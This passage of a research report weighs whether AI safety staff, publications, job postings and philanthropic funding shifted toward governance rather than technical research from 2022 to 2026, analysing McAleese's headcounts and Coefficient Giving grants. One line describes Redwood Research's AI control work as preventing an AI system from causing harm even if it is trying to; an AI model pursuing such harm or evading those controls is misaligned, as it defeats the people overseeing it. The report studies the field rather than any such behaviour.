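The wider search added similar numbers of people to non-technical work and technical research. Leaving them out of the 2025 totals reduces annual growth to 61% for non-technical work and 19% for technical research, so the wider search can't explain the whole gap.

This adjustment somewhat understates the growth of technical research, because the 2022 count includes 80 "other" technical people, mostly independent researchers, students and participants in training programs, and the 2025 count has no such row. Leaving out the "other" rows as well gives growth of 68% for non-technical work and 33% for technical research.

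Governance also appears to have grown faster among the organizations named in both years. Their non-technical staff more than doubled, from 76 to 166, while their technical staff rose by only 13%, from 197 to 223. But these numbers partly reflect changes in McAleese's judgment. In 2022 he lowered his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, to 4 after a reader objected that few people there worked on AI safety. In 2025 his estimate was 25. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of those 25 were relevant.

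The increases at GovAI, from 10 to 40, and at the research group Epoch AI, from 4 to 20, are easier to believe. CSET is about as broad as Leverhulme, but even without those two, the combined size of the other ten non-technical organizations almost doubled, from 62 to 121.

The technical figures are weakest for AI companies. McAleese's estimates rose from 15 to 40 for Anthropic and from 20 to 30 for Google DeepMind, but fell from 20 to 15 for OpenAI. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so 15 would be half a percent of its staff. Technical staff at the organizations in both lists grew as fast as non-technical staff only if McAleese missed about 207 people in 2025. That is possible given how large the companies had become, but nobody has published the staff numbers needed to check.

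### Growth since the end of 2023

The 2025 tables give each organization's founding year, so one can estimate growth without the 2022 count. The estimate starts with everyone who worked at an organization founded by the end of 2023, then adds the staff of newer organizations and subtracts the staff of organizations that closed.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs at the end of 2023 | 522 | 382 |
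| Added by organizations founded in 2024 or 2025 | 107 | 107 |
| Lost through closures | 25 | 0 |
| FTEs in September 2025 | 604 | 489 |
| Growth | 16% | 28% |
| Growth without the EU AI Office | 16% | 15% |
| Growth without the AI Office or Goodfire | 10% | 15% |

New organizations brought exactly the same number of people to each side. Non-technical work grew by a higher percentage because it started from a smaller base and had no recorded closures. (With the uncorrected technical figures, technical growth is 15%.)

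Almost half of the new non-technical staff, 50 of the 107, worked at the EU AI Office, which opened in 2024. It makes sense to include them because the office exists partly to enforce rules on the most capable models. But its safety team's work could just as well count as technical. Counting just half of the 50 as technical would put growth at 20% for technical research and 21% for non-technical work.

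Questioning only the AI Office's inclusion would be selective, because the largest new technical employer is also open to question. Goodfire is an interpretability start-up with 29 FTEs and investors who expect a return, and some people would consider it part of the AI industry more than the AI safety field. Without Goodfire and the AI Office, non-technical work is ahead again, by 15% to 10%.

McAleese recorded three closures on the technical side, all in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at New York University, and the technical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had studied the mathematics of AI alignment for years before turning to communications and policy, so it appears in both tables, as a loss of 10 FTEs from technical research and a gain of 5 for advocacy. It is the clearest case in the data of an organization moving from technical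 research into policy, but it involves very few people.

The non-technical table has no column for closures and doesn't include the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. Leaving out a group that has closed makes the field look smaller in 2023 than it was, and its later growth look faster.

A more serious problem is that this method assigns each organization its present size in every year since it was founded. GovAI grew from about 30 staff to 40 during 2025, but the calculation gives it 40 in every year since 2018. The UK AI Security Institute's 50 technical FTEs all appear in 2023, when the government created it, although it hired many of them later. The calculation therefore measures growth from new organizations but misses changes in the size of existing ones.

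Using the same method for earlier years shows the effect. It gives 294 people doing non-technical work at the end of 2022, more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted that year, and 386 doing technical research, compared with 277. From those higher starting points, technical research grew by 56% up to September 2025 (about 18% a year) and non-technical work by 66% (about 20% a year). Both rates are probably too low, and 78% a year for non-technical work is probably too high.

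### Why the fitted curves suggest the opposite

McAleese also fitted curves to his estimates for 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with staff growing by 21% a year, while a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. One reader concluded from the two curves that governance was growing more slowly than technical research, even in the last three years.

Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as a field gets bigger, while exponential growth keeps the percentage constant and adds more people each year. If both trends continued long enough, technical research would become much larger than governance.

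But the curves cover 15 years, and a line can fit the whole period well while missing a change near the end. McAleese noted that non-technical growth sped up around 2023. He also wrote in a revised version that his straight line corresponded to roughly 30% growth a year, higher than the technical rate. That average includes the early years, when a few new staff could raise the total by a large percentage, so it isn't a good guide to recent growth either.

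The curves also depend on the founding-year assumption. Another reader, who was in the field in 2015, remembered at most 30 researchers working on existential risk from AI at the time, whereas McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and gave the example of Google DeepMind, whose 30 safety researchers appear in the data from the company's founding in 2010. His 2022 version had assumed, more realistically, that each organization grew steadily from its founding. Switching methods raised the early totals and made later growth look slower.

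### Who is missing from the tables?

McAleese found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. He called the final numbers intuitive guesses. Both tables appear to contain errors, based on readers' comments and other published figures.

The non-technical count leaves out several important US policy employers: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, RAND, Horizon and the Secure AI Project. A reader also noted the absence of Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. The table gives the AI Policy Institute one FTE, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's $3.9 million budget for 2026. The table also includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. But it overcounts broad institutes such as Leverhulme and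 perhaps the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The technical table has larger known gaps. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated 18 FTEs there, where the table lists 10. The UK AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure. Correcting these three entries would add at least 68 people. The table also omits several Chinese research groups.

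University researchers are probably the largest group missing from McAleese's count. Someone may spend half their time on alignment without belonging to an AI safety organization or using the term "AI safety". The Berkeley researcher said, and McAleese agreed, that the count really covered people at AI safety organizations and greatly understated the number who work on AI safety.

These gaps affect the sizes of the two sides more clearly than their growth. A count that misses half of technical researchers in both years still gives the right growth rate, but the rate is wrong if the number of people missed grows faster or slower than the number counted. That is likely for governance because of the policy groups founded since 2023, and for technical research because of the companies and universities.

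### Staff numbers since 2025

There is no complete headcount for the past year, when governments passed new laws, election groups hired staff and the AI companies expanded. Policy organizations such as ARI and GovAI kept growing, but there are no comparable figures for technical research.

AI companies don't publish how many people work on safety. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) criticized how little the companies invest in safety compared with making their systems more powerful. A large airliner carries roughly 300 to 400 people. McAleese's tables list 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, so Olson's comparison would hold even if the actual number were several times higher.

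Definitions matter even more at a company than at a nonprofit. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes the product safer, but may work on a product team. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training program, found in interviews that frontier companies separate safety research from adding safety measures to their products. They mostly assign the product work to engineers they already employ. A company could therefore greatly expand its safety work without advertising a job or enlarging its official safety team.

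### Papers and researcher profiles

Technical research appears to have grown much faster when measured by publication counts than by McAleese's staff figures. A search of the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each matching paper once, found 427 papers in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025.

Dividing those papers by McAleese's staff counts gives about 1.5 papers per technical FTE in 2022 and 6.3 in 2025. Many of the new authors probably work in universities and companies that the staff counts leave out. Researchers may also have become more productive, but a fourfold increase in three years is hard to believe.

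Some of the increase also comes from changes in vocabulary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to train chatbots. In a separate search, the number of papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and many of the people who wrote them would not say they work on safety. The combined search used narrower phrases, but "alignment" and similar terms have also spread beyond safety research.

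The closest equivalent for governance is the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, growth of at least 88% a year. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and many legal scholars and political scientists had a reason to add this one after ChatGPT was released. The label also covers subjects such as copyright and discrimination.

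Neither indicator shows which side grew faster. The number of safety papers grew nearly ninefold and the number of governance profiles nearly sevenfold, but growth in papers can't be compared directly with growth in people. Policy researchers also publish much of their work as reports on their own websites or send it privately to officials, so a search of arXiv misses most of what they write.

### A record of 323 events

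One recent history of the field is an attempt to measure its direction from events instead of staff numbers. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organizations, important papers, grants, laws and summits. Each entry gives the date, the people or organizations involved, the subject and a source.

Excluding grants, governance is the largest category for 2024 to mid-2026, with 26 of the 82 events (32%), up from 5 of 33 (15%) in 2022 and 2023. Interpretability and evaluations have 12 each for 2024 to mid-2026.

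This is weak evidence of a shift toward policy because it mostly reflects how the compiler divided and collected the events. Governance is one category, while technical research is split into many, including interpretability, evaluations, robustness and AI control. When the compiler combined the technical categories, they made up about 60% of the events in the latest period.

The compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly than earlier ones, and warns that the number of events reflects how much was collected, not how much happened. Laws and summits are especially easy to collect because governments announce them on official websites with exact dates, while hiring 20 alignment researchers usually adds no event to the record. Even a complete record would be a poor measure of staff numbers, since Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the founding of a one-person research group each count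 as one event.

The record's compiler also used McAleese's analysis to find newly founded organizations. Both sources show a wave of new groups in 2024, but they aren't independent evidence of it, and an organization that McAleese overlooked could easily be missing from both.

### What employers advertise for

Job advertisements come closer to measuring demand for people. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs a job board for work on AI risk and other problems. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reported an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67%. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, though employers still wanted research skills most.

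Part of the increase in policy listings may come from how 80,000 Hours ran its job board. At about the same time, it moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings, which could have led its staff to look harder for governance jobs. The staff also got better at finding jobs of all kinds.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers the AI safety and security jobs posted on the board between March 2023 and March 2026. Of the 3,654 jobs, 43% were labeled as needing research skills, 24% policy, 21% software engineering and 19% information security. A job could have several labels.

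Of the 890 jobs labelled policy, 414, or almost half, were also labelled research, so research jobs can't all be counted as technical. Another 1,157 jobs had a research label but no policy label. Adding software engineering jobs without a research label brings the technical total to roughly 1,500, or about 1.7 for every policy job. McAleese's 2025 count had 1.2 technical staff for every non-technical one, so there is no sign in the advertisements that employers were mainly hiring for policy.

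The mix depends heavily on the employer:

| Employer | Jobs | Asked for research | Asked for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 39% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 40% | 75% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% |

Information security made up 49% of companies' jobs, more than any other field. Those jobs protect models from theft, which matters for safety, but a count of alignment researchers would leave them out. Government bodies other than Britain's institute mostly wanted policy staff. A tracker that covers governments and nonprofits would therefore show much more demand for governance than one that covers companies. These five groups cover less than half of the jobs, because Zurek left many small companies unclassified.

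The analysis has no breakdown by year, so it can't show whether policy's share was rising. The board also misses private hiring, which may be especially common for senior jobs. An employer can advertise one position twice or fill several from one advertisement. Zurek has said she would like to repeat the analysis in 2027, which would give the first real comparison over time.

### The two training pipelines

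Technical research has a much larger supply of trainees, probably four or five for each one in governance. By one estimate from spring 2026, research fellowships in AI safety would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. Governance had about 15 to 20 fellowships, which probably trained around 500 people a year.

But there were three or four times as many technical trainees as technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count, so the trainees can't all have found new jobs at the organizations in his table. Some people take more than one fellowship, and some programs are short or part-time. Some graduates go to universities or companies he missed, and others leave the field.

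It is uncertain how many people stay in the field after a training program. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programs and probably does better than most. GovAI's figure of about 60% includes only long-term jobs in AI governance, so the difference doesn't show that technical training works better.

MATS Research held 23 interviews about hiring demand with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. In technical research, the main obstacle was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers. Organizations with money to hire still turned away promising juniors, because each supervisor can only guide a few people well. Training more beginners would therefore add few technical staff until there were more people to manage them.

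The obstacle in governance was that many candidates understood AI well but didn't know how government works, for example what each agency does or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People learn much of this on the job, so the interviewees recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. MATS Research did fewer interviews about governance, so this finding is less certain, but it fits ARI's habit of recruiting people who have already worked in politics.

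Governance can grow by hiring from government, law and political campaigns, without a large training system of its own. Technical organizations can hire experienced engineers from industry, but those recruits may still need years to learn how to choose good research questions. Comparing fellowships alone would miss this difference and make technical research appear to be growing several times faster than governance.

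The organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems take over more coding and routine experiments. They expected to need more people who can manage projects and turn technical results into policy. Some training programs already make it easier for researchers to move into other kinds of work. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, for example, was also open to researchers who wanted to make that change.

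## Did new funding go disproportionately to governance?

New funding probably did not go disproportionately to governance, judging by the grants whose size and purpose are public. Funding for AI governance grew after 2023, but the largest funder's technical grants more than tripled in 2025, and its biggest known grants of 2026 went mostly to technical research. Donors often disclose less about policy grants than about technical ones, so the gap between the two is probably smaller than it appears.

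### The balance in 2023

The 323-event history of the field lists $18.4 million in grants for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, so governance received 43% of the two combined. By that baseline, later funding went disproportionately to governance only if governance received more than 43% of it.

The history's compiler stressed how quickly governance funding had grown, from $0.4 million in 2018 to 46 times that five years later. The growth rate depends heavily on the choice of years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million over five years to found CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Counting only that grant for 2019 would show governance funding falling by two thirds by 2023. Spreading the grant evenly over its five years would add $11 million to 2023 and put governance ahead of technical research, but the long technical grants would then have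 to be spread too.

The technical figure for 2023 is also uncertain. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $43.4 million in non-policy grants among Open Philanthropy's public AI grants that year, even excluding evaluations. Some of that paid for field-building, which the history counts separately. If $43.4 million replaces the history's technical figure, governance's share falls to 30%. A fair baseline is therefore between 30% and 43%.

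### What Coefficient Giving's totals cover

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

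The funder describes these totals as covering technical AI safety, security and field-building. That description doesn't include governance, but it isn't clear whether the totals exclude it. In the announcement, the funder mentions its new head of US policy separately, which suggests that policy has its own budget. But the funder also cites a grant to Epoch AI as an example of the growth, and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant.

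Other documents from the funder use broad categories. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list technical methods and policy proposals such as SB 53 together as "safeguards". Coefficient Giving said in a job advertisement that it expected its whole catastrophic-risk division to give around $1 billion in 2026. That total includes governance and biosecurity, so not all of it is technical funding.

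The technical team's own grants are a better guide. They rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |
| Technical team's grants | $46 million | $157 million | 241% |
| Remainder | $122 million | $194 million | 59% |

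The subtraction is approximate because the totals cover money committed and the team's figures cover money given, but the gap is large. If the totals include governance, governance would have had to grow much faster than the rest of the remainder to keep up with technical research.

If the totals exclude governance, there are two ways to estimate its 2025 funding. Coefficient Giving expected the division to give more than $500 million in 2025, according to *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. Subtracting the $65 million that went to biosecurity and the $351 million leaves about $84 million for governance, forecasting and other projects. A tally of the funder's public AI grants for 2025 came to about $400 million, and subtracting the $351 million from that leaves about $49 million.

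If governance received between $49 million and $84 million, it got between 24% and 35% of the combined funding for governance and the technical team. That is near the bottom of the 2023 range or below it. Both estimates are rough because the $500 million was a forecast and a minimum, and the $400 million may include grants for risks other than AI.

### Sorting the grants by purpose

No one appears to have published a full classification of Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025 and 2026. For 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical grants, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. Its author classified most grants by name alone and wrote before the year's figures were complete. The funder's later figure of $46 million for the technical team suggests that the analysis missed a good deal of the funding.

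The table below covers nine known grants from 2025 and 2026. It classifies each grant by its main stated purpose, regardless of which team approved it, and counts evaluations as technical work. A grant is mixed if the organization will spend it on more than one kind of work and the funder doesn't divide the money between them. Multiyear grants count in full in the year they were awarded.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Duration | Category |
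|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (two grants) | 2025 | $3.0 million | Not stated | Governance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11.5 million | 2 years | Governance |
| FAR.AI, research and expansion | 2025 | $28.7 million | 3 years | Mixed |
| FAR.AI, events and outreach | 2025 | $6.7 million | 2 years | Field-building |
| Resolution | 2026 | $160 million | Not stated | Technical |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70 million | 2 years | Technical |
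| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million | 3 years | Mixed |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 2026 | $10 million | Initial grant | Field-building |

Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, received the largest grant Coefficient Giving has ever made for AI safety. Redwood Research studies AI control, or how to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

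Some of the classifications are debatable. Epoch AI will expand both its benchmarks, which measure AI systems, and its work on the economics of AI, which is closer to governance. FAR.AI's larger grant pays for a technical team, an internship and fellowship program, and a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant description doesn't include the amount for each.

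About 75% of the money in the four 2026 grants is for technical work, and none is purely for governance. Even if Epoch AI were counted as a governance group, governance's share would be only 22%.

The five grants from 2025 make governance look more important than it was. None of them is purely technical, but the technical team gave out $157 million that year through more than 200 grants. These averaged less than $800,000 each, so a list of large grants misses most of the money.

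The governance grants are much smaller than the technical ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $11,510,081 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Resolution's grant is 14 times as large. Annual amounts are a fairer comparison, and Redwood's grant comes to at least $35 million a year while the institute's comes to about $5.8 million. But those two grants were made more than a year apart, and Coefficient Giving increased its giving considerably in between. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A governance group that applied now might get a larger grant than it would have in 2025.

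Technical research also costs more. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries. GovAI, by comparison, spent about $300,000 per full-time staff member in 2025, including the cost of its short-term fellows and a new office. Most new money could therefore go to technical research even if governance gained staff faster.

The funder's program names don't reliably identify its AI grants. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists GovAI's grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks", and its *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists FAR.AI's events grant under a separate capacity-building program. A count of the main AI program alone would miss both.

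### A new team for US policy

Coefficient Giving is preparing to spend more on governance. In July 2026 it announced Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney oversees its US AI policy grants, its government relations and a fund for economic growth. He previously co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science policy, immigration and AI. Coefficient Giving supported the institute from early on.

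Muehlhauser previously ran US AI policy as part of his governance team, and he helped recruit Watney to take it over. His team, now called "AI Governance & International Policy", may still make some US grants during the transition. A drop in its US grants would not by itself mean that the funder was losing interest in policy.

Coefficient Giving closed its open call for governance proposals in January 2026, which could mislead people in the same way. The funder said it expected its governance giving to keep growing that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps and less time reading applications.

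Coefficient Giving expects each grantmaker on the new team to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more, according to *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Five grantmakers who each gave out $20 million a year would allocate $100 million, more than either estimate of the funder's entire governance giving in 2025. This is still a plan, and the funder has not published a total for the team's grants.

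*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, argued that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A reader objected that several well-known organizations could easily use another $10 million each. The author declined to discuss particular organizations but gave general reasons why a good one can still be short of money, such as wanting to find other donors or waiting for someone to review its grant. If staff time is the main limit, the division of money between governance and technical research depends partly on which team can recruit faster.

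### Other philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the 2025 money in the table below, so the answer for the whole field depends mostly on what it funded. The table uses estimates from summer 2026, many of them rough, and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
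| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $20–40 million, including other causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, is probably the most open of these funders to advocacy. In 2025 it recommended $34.3 million for 89 organizations. One analyst estimated from their websites that $29.4 million (between $28.2 million and $30.6 million) went to AI. The analyst divided the money by cause, such as AI or biosecurity, and didn't separate technical research from governance.

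Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and the ability to switch systems off, all of which would need policy work. But they also include technical projects, such as controls built into AI hardware. Even if the fund had spent all its AI money on governance, the total would have been less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving's technical team gave away in 2025.

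Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. According to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its AI team supported US policy advocacy in 2025, as well as newer fields such as digital sentience. One of its public funds backed programs that train people for government, talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and weapons, and groups that evaluate AI systems. Longview doesn't list most of its grants, so outsiders can't work out how much went to each area.

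The $350 million estimate for Longview in 2026 is shaky. It assumes the second half of the year would match the first, when the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million to $266 million. One very large gift could have caused much of that increase.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds what it calls AI resilience. Its priorities there are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. These could involve some policy work, but the program doesn't seem focused on regulation. The $250 million figure is a guess, based partly on the foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026.

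Foundations outside the AI safety field spend more on governance in the broad sense. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $3 million for a project to give communities a say in how AI is developed, and $500,000 for TechEquity, which campaigns to hold technology companies accountable. Including these grants would raise the governance total, but few people in AI safety would count them because they mostly concern fairness, jobs and public participation rather than catastrophic risk.

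### How the answer changes with a wider count

Some of the largest sums connected with AI safety don't come from philanthropy. They cover different periods, and some are investments or public budgets, so adding them together would be misleading.

| Change to the count | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move evaluations from technical to governance (public 2024 grants) | $19 million | Technical falls from $28 million to $9 million |
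| Add government research programs | $104 million | Raises technical |
| Add government AI institutes | $235 million | Depends on how one classifies the institutes |
| Add venture capital for AI safety and security companies | $268.5 million | Raises technical |
| Add money raised by Public First Action | About $100 million | Raises governance |

Whether evaluations count as technical work or governance made a large difference in 2024, because they received two thirds of the technical money in the public analysis. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put spending on better benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million in 2024, more than half of the technical team's total. The classification matters less for the big 2026 grants to Resolution and Redwood. Both mainly study how to make AI systems safe, so their grants would count as technical even if every evaluation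 were counted as governance.

The 323-event history lists about $339 million in government funding over several years. The research programs are the easiest to classify. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put $74 million into Safeguarded AI, a program that aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. Two US agencies spent $10 million and $20 million on technical research.

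The rest went to government institutes, including about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and its alignment grants, $36.5 million for Canada's institute and $19.7 million for Australia's. These institutes do both technical and governance work. Governance's share of the government total is therefore 69% if all of their money counts as governance and zero if it all counts as technical. The UK institute, the largest, leans toward technical work, judging by its staff.

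The history concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion no longer holds, and it may never have been right. The history found $335 million in individual grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The compiler evidently missed a lot of philanthropic money. For evaluations, the history lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a small fraction of what Berger reported for benchmarks in 2024 alone.

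**Companies.** AI developers don't publish what they spend on safety, but the amount is probably large. In 2025, McAleese counted 90 technical safety staff at four companies. If each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $90 million before computing costs. The real figure could be much higher, since Coefficient Giving says people working on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. The companies also employ policy staff, but much of their work is representing their employer's interests, and it would be odd to count lobbying against a safety bill as AI safety spending.

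The venture capital went to five companies, and Protect AI raised the most, $108.5 million. Several of the five mainly sell security products to businesses. Their investors expect a profit, so the funding reflects the market for AI security more than donors' priorities.

**Political gifts** are the only addition that clearly favors governance. Public First Action had raised roughly $100 million by July 2026, nearly nine times the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy but less than Resolution received from one funder.

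### How much reaches advocates?

Most governance grants pay for research and training. In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, by which he meant lobbying and similar work by 501(c)(4) organizations.

In public grants, he found a share of less than 2%. Since funders don't report everything, he widened the estimate and said he was 90% confident that the true share lay between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with AI safety funding suggested 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%. If total funding is $800 million a year, which is also a guess, 2.5% is $20 million.

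The dollar figure is very uncertain. The former employee thought that total AI safety spending could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Combined with his range for the share, that gives a range of $4 million to $300 million a year for advocacy. He acknowledged that the calculation was rough. He also had a reason to see advocacy as underfunded, since his employer had just closed for lack of money, and he called for more donations to advocacy groups in the same article.

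The low end of his range looks more plausible for 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund together spent about $5 million that year, and part of ARI's spending went to research. Other advocacy groups would add to that total, but they would need to spend many times as much as these two to bring it near $300 million.

By 2026 the estimate was out of date. Public First Action's money alone makes up about 5% of the total if it is counted as advocacy and added to the expected 2026 grants in the table of funders. The comparison is fair only if election spending counts as the same kind of work, since the former employee was writing about groups that meet legislators and their staff, not about television advertisements for candidates.

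### Donors' restrictions and missing grants

Governance funding is harder to trace than technical funding, partly because Coefficient Giving's public database generally covers only grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger. In 2025 they gave more than $200 million out of just over $1 billion. These figures cover all causes, including global health.

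The missing share may be larger for AI governance. In a public discussion around the end of 2024, a critic estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the money that Coefficient Giving influenced. A member of the funder's governance team replied that the estimate was wrong, both overall and for his team specifically.

The same staff member said that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy. Coefficient Giving therefore recommended such groups to other donors, and its database would normally omit those grants. Some policy groups outside the United States are also better off with local funders, and others avoid Good Ventures because of its past or present connections to AI companies.

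People disagreed about whether this restriction reduced total funding for conservative groups. The critic argued that it did, because other donors turned down most of the grants Coefficient Giving recommended to them. The staff member said his team had looked for promising conservative projects for years and found only a few, and that millions of dollars were available for good ones. Both could be right, because a shortage of funders can discourage people from starting organizations, leaving few for a funder to support.

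Groups organized as 501(c)(4)s also have fewer potential donors, because many foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts through which people give to charity) and corporate matching programs can't or won't give to them. The former CAIP employee estimated that this rules out about 38% of American giving. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, left such groups out of its AI recommendations, and the former employee found no sign that the Long-Term Future Fund had ever supported one. Open Philanthropy had one publicly listed advocacy grant, to ARI.

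Advocacy groups rely more on individual donors, who don't have to publish their gifts. Some funders have also said they might choose not to report grants for political advocacy.

Some technical grants are also undisclosed, since Coefficient Giving's other donors also fund technical research and Longview keeps most of its grants private. But technical groups rarely have a political reason to hide a donor. If hidden grants are more common in governance, they could narrow the gap in 2026. But hidden governance grants would have to total more than $230 million, or 20 grants the size of the one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, just to match the funding for Resolution and Redwood.

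## Why did people move into policy, and were they right to?

Judging by the timing and their own accounts, people moved into AI policy mainly because ChatGPT made politicians and the public willing to listen. New laws, stronger models and new money mostly came later, so they do more to explain why the shift grew than why it began. Whether people were right to move depends on what they would have done otherwise. The case for becoming an advocate is fairly strong for someone who would otherwise have been a policy researcher, but much weaker for a technical researcher whose methods the rules will need.

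### Four explanations and their dates

People usually give four explanations for the growth of policy work: public attention after ChatGPT, demand from legislatures and regulators, more capable models that made dangerous AI seem closer, and more money. None of these can explain the policy work that began before them.

| Explanation | When it began | Work that started too early to fit | Work that fits |
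|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | November 2022 | GovAI (2018), CSET (2019) | MIRI's change of mission; the founding of CAIP, ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2023 |
| Bills and regulators | November 2023 in Britain, February 2024 in California | MIRI's change of mission, CAIP | Drafting the EU code; research on how to comply with the new laws |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | The 2023 groups, SB 1047 | Expansion in 2025 and 2026 |
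| Large new donations | 2024 for lobbying, August 2025 for elections | MIRI's change of mission, the 2023 groups | ARI's growth, the super PACs |

Attention is the explanation that best fits the start of the growth, and it has come in more than one wave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public about the danger of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* described people who were already starting to admit that AI might kill everyone, and compared the effect of the resignation to an avalanche. That wave came too late to affect the published staff counts.

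Demand from governments is harder to separate from the work it supposedly caused, because AI safety groups created some of that demand themselves by sponsoring SB 1047. The EU is a clearer case of demand that began with government. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and later needed outside experts to write the code of practice. Some demand was informal. *An AI Safety Career Switch Postmortem* describes a Canadian master's student who emailed research summaries to a senior official seeking AI safety research. The student's supervisor asked for an outside expert to assess the thesis, because nobody at their school of international affairs knew enough about AI.

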